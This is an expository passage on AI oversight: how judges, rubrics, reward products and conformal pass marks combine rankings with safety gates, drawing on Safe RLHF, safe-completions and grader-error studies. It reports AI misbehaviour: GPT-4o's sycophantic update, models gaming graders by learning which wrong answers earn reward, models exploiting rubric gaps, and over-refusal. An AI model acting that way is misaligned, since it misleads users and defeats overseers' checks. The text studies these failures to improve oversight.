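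Limiting the number of attempts also saves computation. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that models write longer outputs for inputs they rarely get right, so the attempts least likely to succeed use the most computation.

If resampling fails, the system can refuse to answer. Refusing does little harm when the request is for a film review, but a nurse treating a sick child still needs to know the dose, so a refusal should at least direct her to someone who knows it.

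The system can also pass the question to a stronger judge or a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an unsure judge looks for more evidence and, if still unsure, flags the case for human review. This suits a judge who doesn't know the dose, since a reference book would list it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a system that costs less to run, in which a fast decision model called Jev decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a stronger judge.

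A judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether any candidate is acceptable. When Munot gave Jev and a similar model lists with no correct option, they chose one every time, with an average confidence between 49% and 87%. A system that escalates only uncertain choices would let many of these wrong choices through. An explicit reject option gives the judge a way to flag such lists, provided the judge uses it.

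Escalation also requires enough reviewers to handle the cases. If the guardrail in Rho and Lee's experiment had sent every prompt it left unanswered to a reviewer, the reviewer would have received 44% of all prompts. For 62% of those prompts, the best candidate answer was already acceptable.

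## Adding a pass/fail check to a ranking

With a reject option, one judge compares the answers and applies the standard in a single step. An overseer can also have one judge rank the answers and another check whether each one meets the standard. The overseer then needs a rule for combining the results, and some widely used rules let an answer win even if it fails the check.

### Four rules for one pair of answers

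Suppose answer A scores 9 out of 10 for helpfulness but fails a safety check, while answer B scores 5 and passes. A fail counts as 0 and a pass as 1. The table shows what four rules return for this pair and what they would return if B also failed.

| Rule | A fails, B passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the answers that fail, then rank the rest | B | nothing |
| Add helpfulness to three times safety | A (9 against 8) | A (9 against 5) |
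| Multiply helpfulness by safety | B (5 against 0) | a tie at 0 |
| Maximise helpfulness, on condition that every answer passes | B | no solution |

In the first rule the check is a gate, a pass/fail test that an answer must clear however well it ranks.

The weighted sum picks A because three points for safety don't make up for four points of helpfulness. Any weight above 4 would have picked B, and a weight above 10 would rank every passing answer above every failing one. But if both answers failed, the sum would still pick A. With a weight of 11, the overseer could prevent this by rejecting every total below 11, which would turn the sum into a gate. With a weight of 3, no pass mark can separate safe answers from unsafe ones, because a total of 8 could come from a safe answer with a helpfulness of 5 or an unsafe one with a helpfulness of 8.

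The product picks B, but using it has several problems. When both answers fail, software that returns the highest score will still return one of them unless it is programmed to treat 0 as no answer. An unhelpful refusal scores 0, the same as a dangerous answer. The product also works as a pass/fail check only if the safety score is all or nothing. If the judge gives A a safety score of 0.6 for a borderline violation, A beats B with a product of 5.4.

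The condition in the last row gives the same result as a gate because it applies to every answer. In training, developers usually apply the condition to the average instead. Suppose ten prompts each have an A and a B, and the developer allows 20% of the answers to fail. Choosing A on two prompts and B on eight then gives the highest average helpfulness allowed, 5.8, compared with 5 for choosing B every time. If both answers to one prompt fail, this rule can return the more helpful one and count it against the allowance.

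Written checklists are often scored as a weighted sum. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rubric as a list of criteria, each marked 0 or 1, whose weighted marks add up to a single score. If a rubric has hard and soft criteria, each type gets a fixed weight. If one hard criterion counts for 3 and each of four soft ones counts for 1, an answer that meets only the soft criteria scores 4 out of 7 and beats an answer that meets only the hard one, which scores 3. The paper also notes that an overseer can work out a comparison from the separate marks but can't recover the marks from a comparison. Keeping the marks lets the overseer change how they're combined later without asking the judge again.

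### A harm score with a meaningful zero

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) developed a method for training a language model under a safety constraint. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that gives instructions ranks higher on helpfulness, the refusal ranks higher on harmlessness, and only the refusal is labelled safe.

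Asking separate questions made the annotators somewhat more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The team trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels together. For each pair, the cost model's training penalty is

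−log σ(cost of the more harmful − cost of the less harmful) − log σ(s × cost), with the second term added once for each response

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty.

Suppose draft A gives the child 3,000 milligrams and draft B gives 4,000, so both are harmful and B is worse. The table shows the penalty for two sets of costs.

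| Costs of A and B | Penalty from the ranking | Penalty from the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| −3 and −1 | 0.13 | 4.36 | 4.49 |

Both rows fit the ranking equally well, but the first fits the labels better, so training pushes both costs above zero. A positive cost then means that the model classifies a response as harmful. Dai and colleagues interpret the labels as comparisons with an imaginary response exactly on the boundary, with a cost of 0, so the labels are closely related to the outside option.

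The rankings still matter when labels are available. When the team used only a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. This makes sense because both overdoses get the same label, and only the ranking shows that 4,000 milligrams is worse.

### Constraining the average

Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise helpfulness on condition that every response had a cost of 0 or less. This would have been a gate. But it is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a condition on the average:

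average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger d requires a lower average cost. Suppose d is 0, nine of ten responses have a cost of 1, and the other has a cost of −9. The average is 0, so the model satisfies the condition even though the cost model classifies nine of the ten responses as harmful.

During training, the language model maximises a weighted sum, reward minus λ times cost, but the weight λ isn't fixed. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that work with images, gives a formula for the adjustment in which the logarithm of λ changes by a step size times λ times the average cost. In the example with scores of 9 and 5, a weight that started at 3 would rise until it passed 4 and training favoured B. Once the average cost was well below the limit, the weight could fall below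 4 again, and training would favour A.

The method worked well by the standards of 2023. Starting with Alpaca-7B, Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training and added new adversarial prompts from the second round on. The share of responses that people labelled harmful on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful. The team tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, for comparison. The extreme ones sacrificed helpfulness or harmlessness, and the moderate ones improved both less than the adjustable weight did. (GPT-4 judged this last test.)

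The 2.45% comes from labels on individual responses, so it measures how often the model still failed. An overseer would need another check to stop those failures from reaching users, and the paper recommends adding checks before and after the model responds. The cost model couldn't reliably serve as that check by itself. The sign of its score correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 85.9% in the third.

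### Stricter conditions and cheaper training

Later methods change the condition or the way the model learns to meet it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty for breaking the constraint. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts DPO to the problem, and notes that Safe RLHF needs trained reward, cost and language models, which take a lot of memory and computation. *BSO* (2026) uses ordinary preference pairs in which each answer also has a binary safety label.

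*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes. The paper also describes two methods that replace the condition on average cost. HC-RLHF aims for a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD constrains the distribution of costs, which could prevent one very safe response from making up for nine harmful ones.

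*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares its method, PbCRL, with Safe RLHF and with training on helpfulness alone. It reports win rates against the model before this training.

| Training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

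PbCRL improved on Safe RLHF by 5.6 percentage points in harmlessness without losing helpfulness. But a harmlessness win rate only compares responses, so it doesn't show how many of the winning ones were safe. The first row also shows that a limit on average cost can be easy to meet. If a cost of 0 marks the boundary of safety, as it does in Safe RLHF, the model trained only to be helpful would already have met a limit of 0.

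### OpenAI's product of safety and helpfulness

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes safe-completions, a method OpenAI used to train GPT-5 that judges the model's response instead of the user's request. OpenAI had trained earlier models, such as o3, to comply with a request or refuse it depending on what the user seemed to intend. In one example, two prompts ask for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that reads like a technical exercise but refused the one worded more suspiciously.

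One reward model scores how well a response follows OpenAI's written safety policy, and another scores how helpful it is. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the final reward is their product. A fully compliant response gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline, minor violation gets something in between.

The policy therefore works as a pass/fail check only for severe or definite violations. A borderline response with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.6 earns 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, slightly more than a fully compliant response with a helpfulness of 0.5. OpenAI says the aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, but the reward lets greater helpfulness make up for some borderline violations. Partial scores are useful in training because the less serious of two borderline violations loses less reward.

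OpenAI also addressed the product's problem with bare refusals by counting indirect help in the helpfulness score, such as explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative. For the question about pyrotechnics, GPT-5 declined to give figures but offered to help the user prepare a checklist for suppliers. A response like this can pass the safety check and still earn a reward, so the model usually has something acceptable to write even when the request is dangerous.

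In its main tests, OpenAI used a grading model to label every response safe or unsafe, then averaged helpfulness over the safe responses only. The cleanest experiment compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and four responses per prompt. Safe-completion training made responses safer when the user's purpose was unclear, kept safety about the same otherwise, and increased helpfulness.

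The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. The scale explains part of this. A hard refusal gets a 1, while a response that doesn't help with the task but offers safety education or general guidance gets a 2, so a model could gain a point by adding useful advice to its refusals. That helps the user, but less than a one-point gain might seem to.

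For another 2,000 prompts, people rated the safety of each response on a fixed scale and chose the more helpful of two responses.

| Model | Responses rated safe | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Yuan and colleagues treat the two experimental models as equally safe. The comparison of o3 with GPT-5 is less informative about the method, because those models also differ in capability, architecture and training data. About 10% of the responses from both newer models still seemed unsafe to the reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy and applied their own standards.

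The remaining failures were less serious, which a pass/fail count alone would not have shown. On prompts about dangerous biology, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Kimi K2's mandatory rubrics

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, combined comparisons with written standards when it trained its model Kimi K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model judges its own responses on tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing. It compares them in pairs against three sets of rubrics and ranks them by the results. Core rubrics cover clarity, conversation and objectivity. Prescriptive rubrics forbid certain habits, such as opening with praise for the user's question. Annotators write the third set for particular kinds of request.

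These rubrics guide the comparison, and developers can mark some as mandatory, but the report says K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". A response that breaks a mandatory rule can therefore still win if the judge rates it highly enough on other criteria. The training algorithm then subtracts the average reward for each prompt, so if every response broke a mandatory rule, it would still reinforce the best one.

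Moonshot wanted this flexibility so that the judge's standards could develop along with the model. It kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers to improve the judge's subjective judgments too. A fixed pass/fail check would also be a poor fit for a rubric like conversational fluency, which has no obvious minimum.

Moonshot used actual pass/fail checks in other parts of the same project. When the team built training data for software tool use, a model judged each simulated attempt against a rubric for the task, and the team kept only the attempts that met the success criteria.

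The rubrics can also make the winning answer worse. The report warns that they may favour confident answers even when the question is uncertain, because the prescriptive rules penalise phrases like "I might be wrong". If two drafts give the nurse different doses, the judge could prefer the wrong one because the other admits doubt. Using this rule as a pass/fail check would be worse, because it would reject the honest draft outright.

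*Open Rubric System* (2026) includes absolute standards more explicitly. Its prompt for comparing two answers first lists red lines for safety, instructions and facts. It then labels each criterion as a hard stop, core, important or a highlight. A hard stop works as a pass/fail check only if failing it overrides every other criterion. If the software instead adds it to the total with a large weight, enough smaller merits can still outweigh a failure.

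### Training pairs whose winner must qualify

A developer who trains with DPO can apply the pass/fail check to the training data. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Huawei did this for a model that answers questions about images. The team had language models write a rubric for each question, with essential criteria that a sound answer must meet and additional criteria for useful extras. The model in training then wrote 32 answers to each question. A judge gave every answer no credit, partial credit or full credit on each criterion, and the team took the median of three attempts.

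Two answers could form a training pair only if they met these conditions:

- The preferred answer got full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one partial credit, and didn't repeat itself endlessly or mix languages.
- The rejected answer failed at least one essential criterion or got partial credit on at least two.
- The preferred answer's weighted total was higher by at least 5 points.

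For each question, the team then kept the four valid pairs with the largest gaps, using no answer more than twice. They discarded questions with no valid pairs. With the dose as an essential criterion, the two fatal drafts could never form a pair, no matter how much better organised draft A was.

An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes, supports these requirements. The table shows scores on Huawei's own benchmark.

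| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 59.48 |
| Before training, told to be concise | 52.36 |
| Trained with all the rules | 61.01 |
| Trained without the essential-criteria rules | 58.36 |

Dropping the essential-criteria rules lowered the score by 2.65 points, and performance fell in all four areas of the benchmark. Training without the rules still seems to have been better than no training. The fair baseline for that comparison is 52.36, because both trained models learned to write concisely. The team removed the requirements for the preferred and rejected answers together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from requiring the preferred answer to be good. It also covers only one model and one private benchmark.

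Yu and colleagues also found that checking only an answer's outcome can make a model worse. Before training, the model averaged 81.14 on three public benchmarks. Training on pairs chosen by outcome alone lowered the average to 75.82, while training on pairs chosen using the rubrics raised it to 82.69. Both sets of pairs came from the model's own answers. An answer can reach the right result through a misread chart or faulty reasoning, and checking only the result would let training reinforce those mistakes.

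The check changes which pairs DPO trains on, but DPO still learns only from the contrast within each pair. Filtering also discards some useful data. Yao and colleagues improved a model with pairs in which every answer was wrong, and requiring the winner to pass would have rejected all of them. The check makes most sense when the model already writes some good answers, as Yu and colleagues' model apparently did on many of its questions.

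### An update that users liked

The same choice between ranking and checking comes up when a company releases a model. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update turned out to be sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week by then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

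Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new model and compare the results with those of the old one. The A/B tests used ratings of single responses, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of their impressions alone, and chose to launch.

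At the time, OpenAI already required updates to pass safety tests, and this one did. Those tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests of other misbehaviour, including deception, mainly tracked progress and didn't directly block a launch. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it.

Part of the problem came from combining reward signals in a weighted sum during training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the team tested it alone. In a weighted sum, adding a reward for pleasing the user can have the same effect as reducing the penalty for flattery.

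After the withdrawal, OpenAI announced that:

- problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch in the same way as other safety risks
- it would block launches on indirect measurements or expert judgment, even when A/B tests looked good
- the release process would include tests for sycophancy
- some updates would go to volunteer testers first

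The second commitment reverses the April decision. Under the new policy, users' preference for an update can't make up for a serious problem with its behaviour. The announcement doesn't set a numerical pass mark for sycophancy, so somebody still has to decide how much is too much. Commercial pressure could influence that decision, but waiting for an exact measure would have left the experts' concerns with no effect.

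### What a gate costs

The most familiar drawback is over-refusal, where a system turns down requests it could safely answer. Yuan and colleagues explain that, under the older approach, OpenAI's policy staff might have to choose between refusing every virology question and leaving an opening for dangerous ones. Checking the response allows a finer distinction. OpenAI's revised policy on crime is based on whether a response would make harm materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not detailed instructions. But if someone states that they want to cause harm, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to others.

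A faulty gate also loses good answers. Suppose it classifies 86% of safe answers and 86% of harmful ones correctly, which is close to the overall accuracy of the last Safe RLHF cost model. If 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the gate rejects 43 of them along with 133 safe answers. Ranking the remaining answers can't recover the safe ones it rejected. A weighted sum can still accept a very good answer that gets one mistaken mark, but for the same reason it can accept an answer that is helpful and dangerous.

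Some standards are hard to write down before anyone has seen the failures. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) observes that rubrics written in advance tend to describe what a good answer contains more than what a bad one might contain. In one example, about how to test for carbon dioxide, the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, even if the answer adds something false. The model can learn to exploit such gaps during training, after the rubric is written.

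The paper's remedy is to compare the model's answers during training and turn the differences into new criteria. If one answer about carbon dioxide adds that the limewater reaction is specific to that gas, the comparison can help the judge notice the claim and write a criterion that covers it. But comparing answers that share a mistake may not reveal it, so if every draft recommends 3,000 milligrams, the judge is unlikely to write a criterion about the dose.

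## Setting the pass mark with a fallible judge

A pass/fail check needs a judge who can tell whether a single answer meets the standard. A judge weaker than the model it oversees may be unable to do this, as happened when weak judges graded SimpleQA answers directly. An overseer can still use such a judge by measuring its errors on answers of known quality and setting the pass mark to account for them. The measurement stays valid only while new answers resemble those used to make it.

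### Strong models grading school mathematics

Strong models misgrade work even when they are given the solution. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, and had experts score them step by step. Four models then scored the same answers using the reference solution and the marking scheme. The team repeated this with 224 solutions written by language models posing as students.

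| Judge | Student work: exact score | Student work: off by 2 points or more | Model-written work: exact score | Model-written work: off by 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

A vague marking scheme doesn't explain these errors, because when a second person regraded 50 of the student answers, 82% of the scores matched the first expert's exactly and none differed by two points or more. The team also examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini's scores were furthest off. In the largest group, 26 answers, Gemini and the expert differed on how heavily to penalise a mistake, and Gemini often gave credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

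An overseer of AI systems mostly grades text written by models, so the right-hand columns are more relevant. Even there, the best judge was off by at least two points on about one answer in eight. Such an error changes the verdict only when an answer is near the pass mark, so an overseer could send the close cases to a person. But these judges had a marking scheme and could probably have solved the problems themselves, and a weaker judge may have neither advantage.

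### What a model learns from its grader's mistakes

If developers train a model on a grader's verdicts, the grader's mistakes also affect the model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. They varied the grader and its strictness across 814 training runs.

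One grader, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated the probability that an answer was correct. With a pass mark of 0.5, it accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Because the grader was so lenient, the models learned to answer every question, even if they had to guess. On new questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave 18 wrong answers per 100, compared with 11 when an answer key had supplied the rewards. The specific errors that judges had accepted in training mostly didn't carry over to new questions. Judges accepted their own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones.

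Raising the pass mark caused a different problem. When Yue and Vance made the Qwen judge strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers, Llama learned to say "I don't know" when asked for the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. It refused to name 98% of the 187 it could name before training, yet kept naming the capitals of present-day countries. The training questions included only twelve former-state capitals that Llama had answered correctly, and the judge had rejected eleven of them. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 for the Roman Republic, just below the pass mark of 0.98.

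Yue and Vance then took a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did and changed only those twelve verdicts by hand. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Overall accuracy and refusal rate don't reveal a loss like this, so an overseer has to check a grader's errors by type of question. Adding judges didn't help, because a majority vote of five still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers.

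### A good check can pass mostly bad answers

How much an overseer can trust a pass depends on what share of the answers being checked are good. Suppose a check passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and the overseer applies it to 10,000 answers.

| Good answers among the 10,000 | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Share of passed answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,750 | 500 | 90% |
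| 2,000 (20%) | 1,900 | 800 | 70% |
| 500 (5%) | 475 | 950 | 33% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, bad answers are so common that the tenth of them that pass outnumber the good answers that pass, even though nearly all the good ones do. For 90% of the passed answers in that row to be good, the check could pass only about one bad answer in 180. This matters most when a model is working at the limit of its ability, because good answers are rare then and a weaker judge is also more likely to make mistakes.

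An overseer who knows the check's error rates can estimate how many answers are bad from the share that it rejects. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula for this:

share rejected = share of good answers rejected + (share of bad answers rejected − share of good answers rejected) × failure rate

Suppose the overseer will tolerate a model that fails on up to 10% of requests. The check rejects 5% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, so it should reject at most 5% + 85% × 10%, or 13.5%, of an acceptable model's answers. If it rejects about 86% of a batch, roughly 95% of the batch is bad, and the overseer shouldn't rely on the answers that passed, because the rejection rate doesn't let the overseer tell which of them are bad.

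The overseer needs some expert labels to estimate the error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of answers labelled by both experts and the judge with a much larger set labelled by the judge alone. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) argue in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, for the most capable models, adding a model judge helps no more than doubling the expert-labelled data would, so the judge can replace at most half of the expert labels.

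### Choosing a pass mark from labelled answers

An overseer could label a sample of answers and choose the most lenient pass mark with a tolerable error rate. But the error rate in the sample may be low by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi give a procedure that allows for this in *Trust or Escalate* (2024; ICLR 2025). They use it to decide when to trust a judge's comparison of two answers, but the calculation also works for a pass mark.

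Suppose the overseer wants at most 10% of passed answers to be bad and accepts a 5% risk of choosing a pass mark that breaks this limit. Experts have labelled several hundred answers as good or bad, and the judge has scored them from 1 to 10. The overseer then takes these steps:

1. List the possible pass marks in advance, from the strictest to the most lenient.
2. At the strictest mark, count the answers that pass and the bad ones among them.
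3. Find the highest true error rate at which a sample would still contain so few bad answers at least 5% of the time. This is the upper bound.
4. If the bound is 10% or less, try the next mark. Stop at the first mark that fails, and use the one before it.

| Pass mark | Answers passed | Bad answers among them | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% |
| 8 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 8.9% |
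| 7 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 11.3% |

The overseer chooses 8. A pass mark of 7 looks acceptable in the sample, but the true error rate at that mark could plausibly be above 10%. Even with no errors, at least 29 answers have to pass before the upper bound on the error rate falls below 10%.

Testing marks in a fixed order lets the overseer try many of them without increasing the 5% risk, as trying them all and keeping the best-looking one would. But if the judge gives its highest scores to confident nonsense, the first mark fails and nothing passes. Jung and colleagues assume that errors generally become more common as the threshold falls. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) warn that this may not hold in practice and train a separate model to estimate the judge's confidence.

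Newer work often uses conformal methods, which choose a threshold from held-out labelled data to keep the error rate within a stated limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests up to 200 thresholds in the same strict-to-lenient order. Its standard formula adds √(log(2/δ) / (2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of answers passed and δ is the accepted risk. This gives an upper bound of 17.6% for the pass mark of 8, nearly twice the exact bound. To bring the bound below 10%, 185 answers would have to pass without an error, compared with 29 under the exact method, so the choice of formula can matter as much as collecting more labels.

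*SCOPE* (2026) treats the limit as a budget for errors in comparisons. With a 10% limit, each correct verdict adds 0.1 to the budget and each wrong one uses 0.9, so nine correct verdicts offset one mistake. If no threshold stays within the budget, the judge gives no verdicts. The limit is guaranteed only on average over the labelled samples an overseer might draw, so an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that breaks it.

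### What the guarantees deliver

Jung and colleagues tested their procedure with a chain of three judges, in which a cheap model passes low-confidence comparisons to a more expensive one. They used 500 human preferences to set the thresholds and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. When the target was 90% agreement with people about which of two summaries was better, the judges gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of runs, above the guaranteed minimum of 90%. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate alone met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

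This is good evidence that the upper bound is worth calculating. But the guarantee covers only whether people would choose the same winner, so it can hold even when following either answer would be fatal.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* limits the error rate of absolute judgments. Small models judged whether single answers to factual questions were correct, and when unsure, they searched the web before abstaining. The average error rate stayed at or below the limit for every combination of judge, answering model and dataset. Weak judges had lower coverage, the share of answers on which they gave a verdict. The table shows coverage for Qwen3-8B's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

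| Judge | Coverage with a 5% error limit | Coverage with a 10% limit | Coverage with a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 4% | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 26% | 86% |

With a strict limit, even the largest of these judges left almost every answer to human reviewers. Web search helped when the limit was looser. With a 20% limit, Qwen3-8B's coverage on HotpotQA was only 5% without web search.

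The limit applies to passes and rejections together, so it can hide a high error rate among the passes. Suppose a judge passes 20 answers, rejects 80, and makes ten mistakes, all among the passes. Its overall error rate is 10%, but half of the answers it passed are bad. An overseer who wants to limit false acceptances should calculate the bound from the passed answers alone.

Two details of the study weaken its guarantee. The main results use labels from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference, so the results show agreement with that model's labels. The proof applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main method searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. The paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for this search.

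### When the bound no longer holds

All these guarantees assume that future answers come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. In the base-rate example, an overseer who measures the check on a batch in which half the answers are good finds that 9.5% of the passed answers are bad. If the questions then get harder and only 5% of the model's answers are good, 67% of the passed answers are bad, even though the judge is no worse than before.

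Smaller changes may do little harm. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of models and tested them on answers from another. The thresholds still met their targets more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its web searches about three months later, and the old thresholds kept errors within the limits even though many search results had changed.

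None of those answers came from models trained to satisfy the judge. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepts an arbitrary 35% of possible wrong answers, chosen by a formula that no model could work out. After a model was trained against it, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had learned which ones earned a reward. An overseer relying on the original 35% would have underestimated false acceptances by more than half.

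The rate was still 35–36% on new questions because the grader's mistakes followed no pattern. Real judges, however, often make systematic mistakes. When Yue and Vance used a grader that rewarded long answers, the model wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A judge that favors long or confident answers can therefore raise false acceptances on new questions too. After training, the overseer needs fresh expert labels on the new model's answers. Best-of-N sampling also requires fresh expert labels, and the pass mark has to rise with N.

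A bound can also hold on average but fail for an important category of answers. If 5% of all passed answers are bad, all the bad ones could be about children's doses. The former-state capitals were a small category of this kind, and the overseer can detect such a category only by labelling enough answers within it.

Sending doubtful cases to another judge has limited benefit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with three fast language models on benchmarks with human judgments. On the verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong, the other judges made the same mistake 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. A system that sent Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these models was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds.

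### Comparing with a barely acceptable answer

A judge that is better at comparing answers than grading them can still apply an absolute standard if the overseer has a barely acceptable reference answer, such as the pharmacist's answer R with the right dose. The judge compares each draft with R, and a draft passes if it is at least as good.

When a judge compares an answer with a reference, any error that affects both equally cancels. In the earlier error model, with a shared variance of 4 and a separate variance of 1 for each answer, a judge who grades an answer one point above the pass mark passes it 67% of the time. Comparing the answer with a reference exactly at the pass mark raises this to 76%. If the shared variance is 1 and the separate variance 4, the comparison instead lowers the pass rate from 67% to 64%, because misreading the reference adds more error than the comparison removes.

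The reference has to be close to the standard. The "high-quality" reference in a grading prompt from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, would set too strict a pass mark.

A barely acceptable reference is also easy to beat on everything except the essentials. R is plain, so a well-organised draft might win an overall comparison even if it recommends 3,000 milligrams. The judge should instead decide whether the draft is at least as good as R on each essential requirement, starting with the dose.

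Someone who knows the subject has to certify that R is barely acceptable. The pharmacist does this once, and a weaker judge can then compare many drafts with R. But certifying an answer as barely acceptable is harder than certifying it as correct, because the pharmacist has to decide how poor a usable answer may be. If the pharmacist sets that level too low, the judge repeats the mistake in every comparison with R.

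The overseer should also tell the judge that R's dose is correct. Otherwise, a judge that believes 3,000 milligrams is normal would prefer the fatal draft to R. Once told, the judge only has to notice that the doses differ. In Yue and Vance's experiments, models trained by a Qwen judge that saw the correct answers kept naming the former-state capitals. But for a task that no available expert can check, nobody can certify that the reference is correct.

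Some training methods use references that nobody has certified. In *RRC* (2026), a judge compares each answer with a few anchor answers, and the reward is proportional to the number of anchors the answer beats. The anchors come from a separate reference model, so they don't change as the model in training improves. The standard is therefore stable, but its level is unknown. For example, if every anchor recommends 3,000 milligrams, a draft that recommends a fatal dose can still beat them all.

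*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds quality labels to preference training by applying two thresholds to scores from a reward model and two model judges. It first subtracts the average score of all the training answers, so each label depends on how an answer compares with that average. The judges' scores are weighted sums in which safety counts for only 10%, so an unsafe answer can still score well.

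### When the preferences form a cycle

Suppose R sets the pass mark, and the judge prefers draft A to R and draft B to A, but R to B. If only direct comparisons with R count, the overseer still gets one verdict on each draft: A passes and B fails, even though B beats A. Accepting any draft that beats an accepted one would let B through, and a longer chain of such wins could end with a draft far below the standard.

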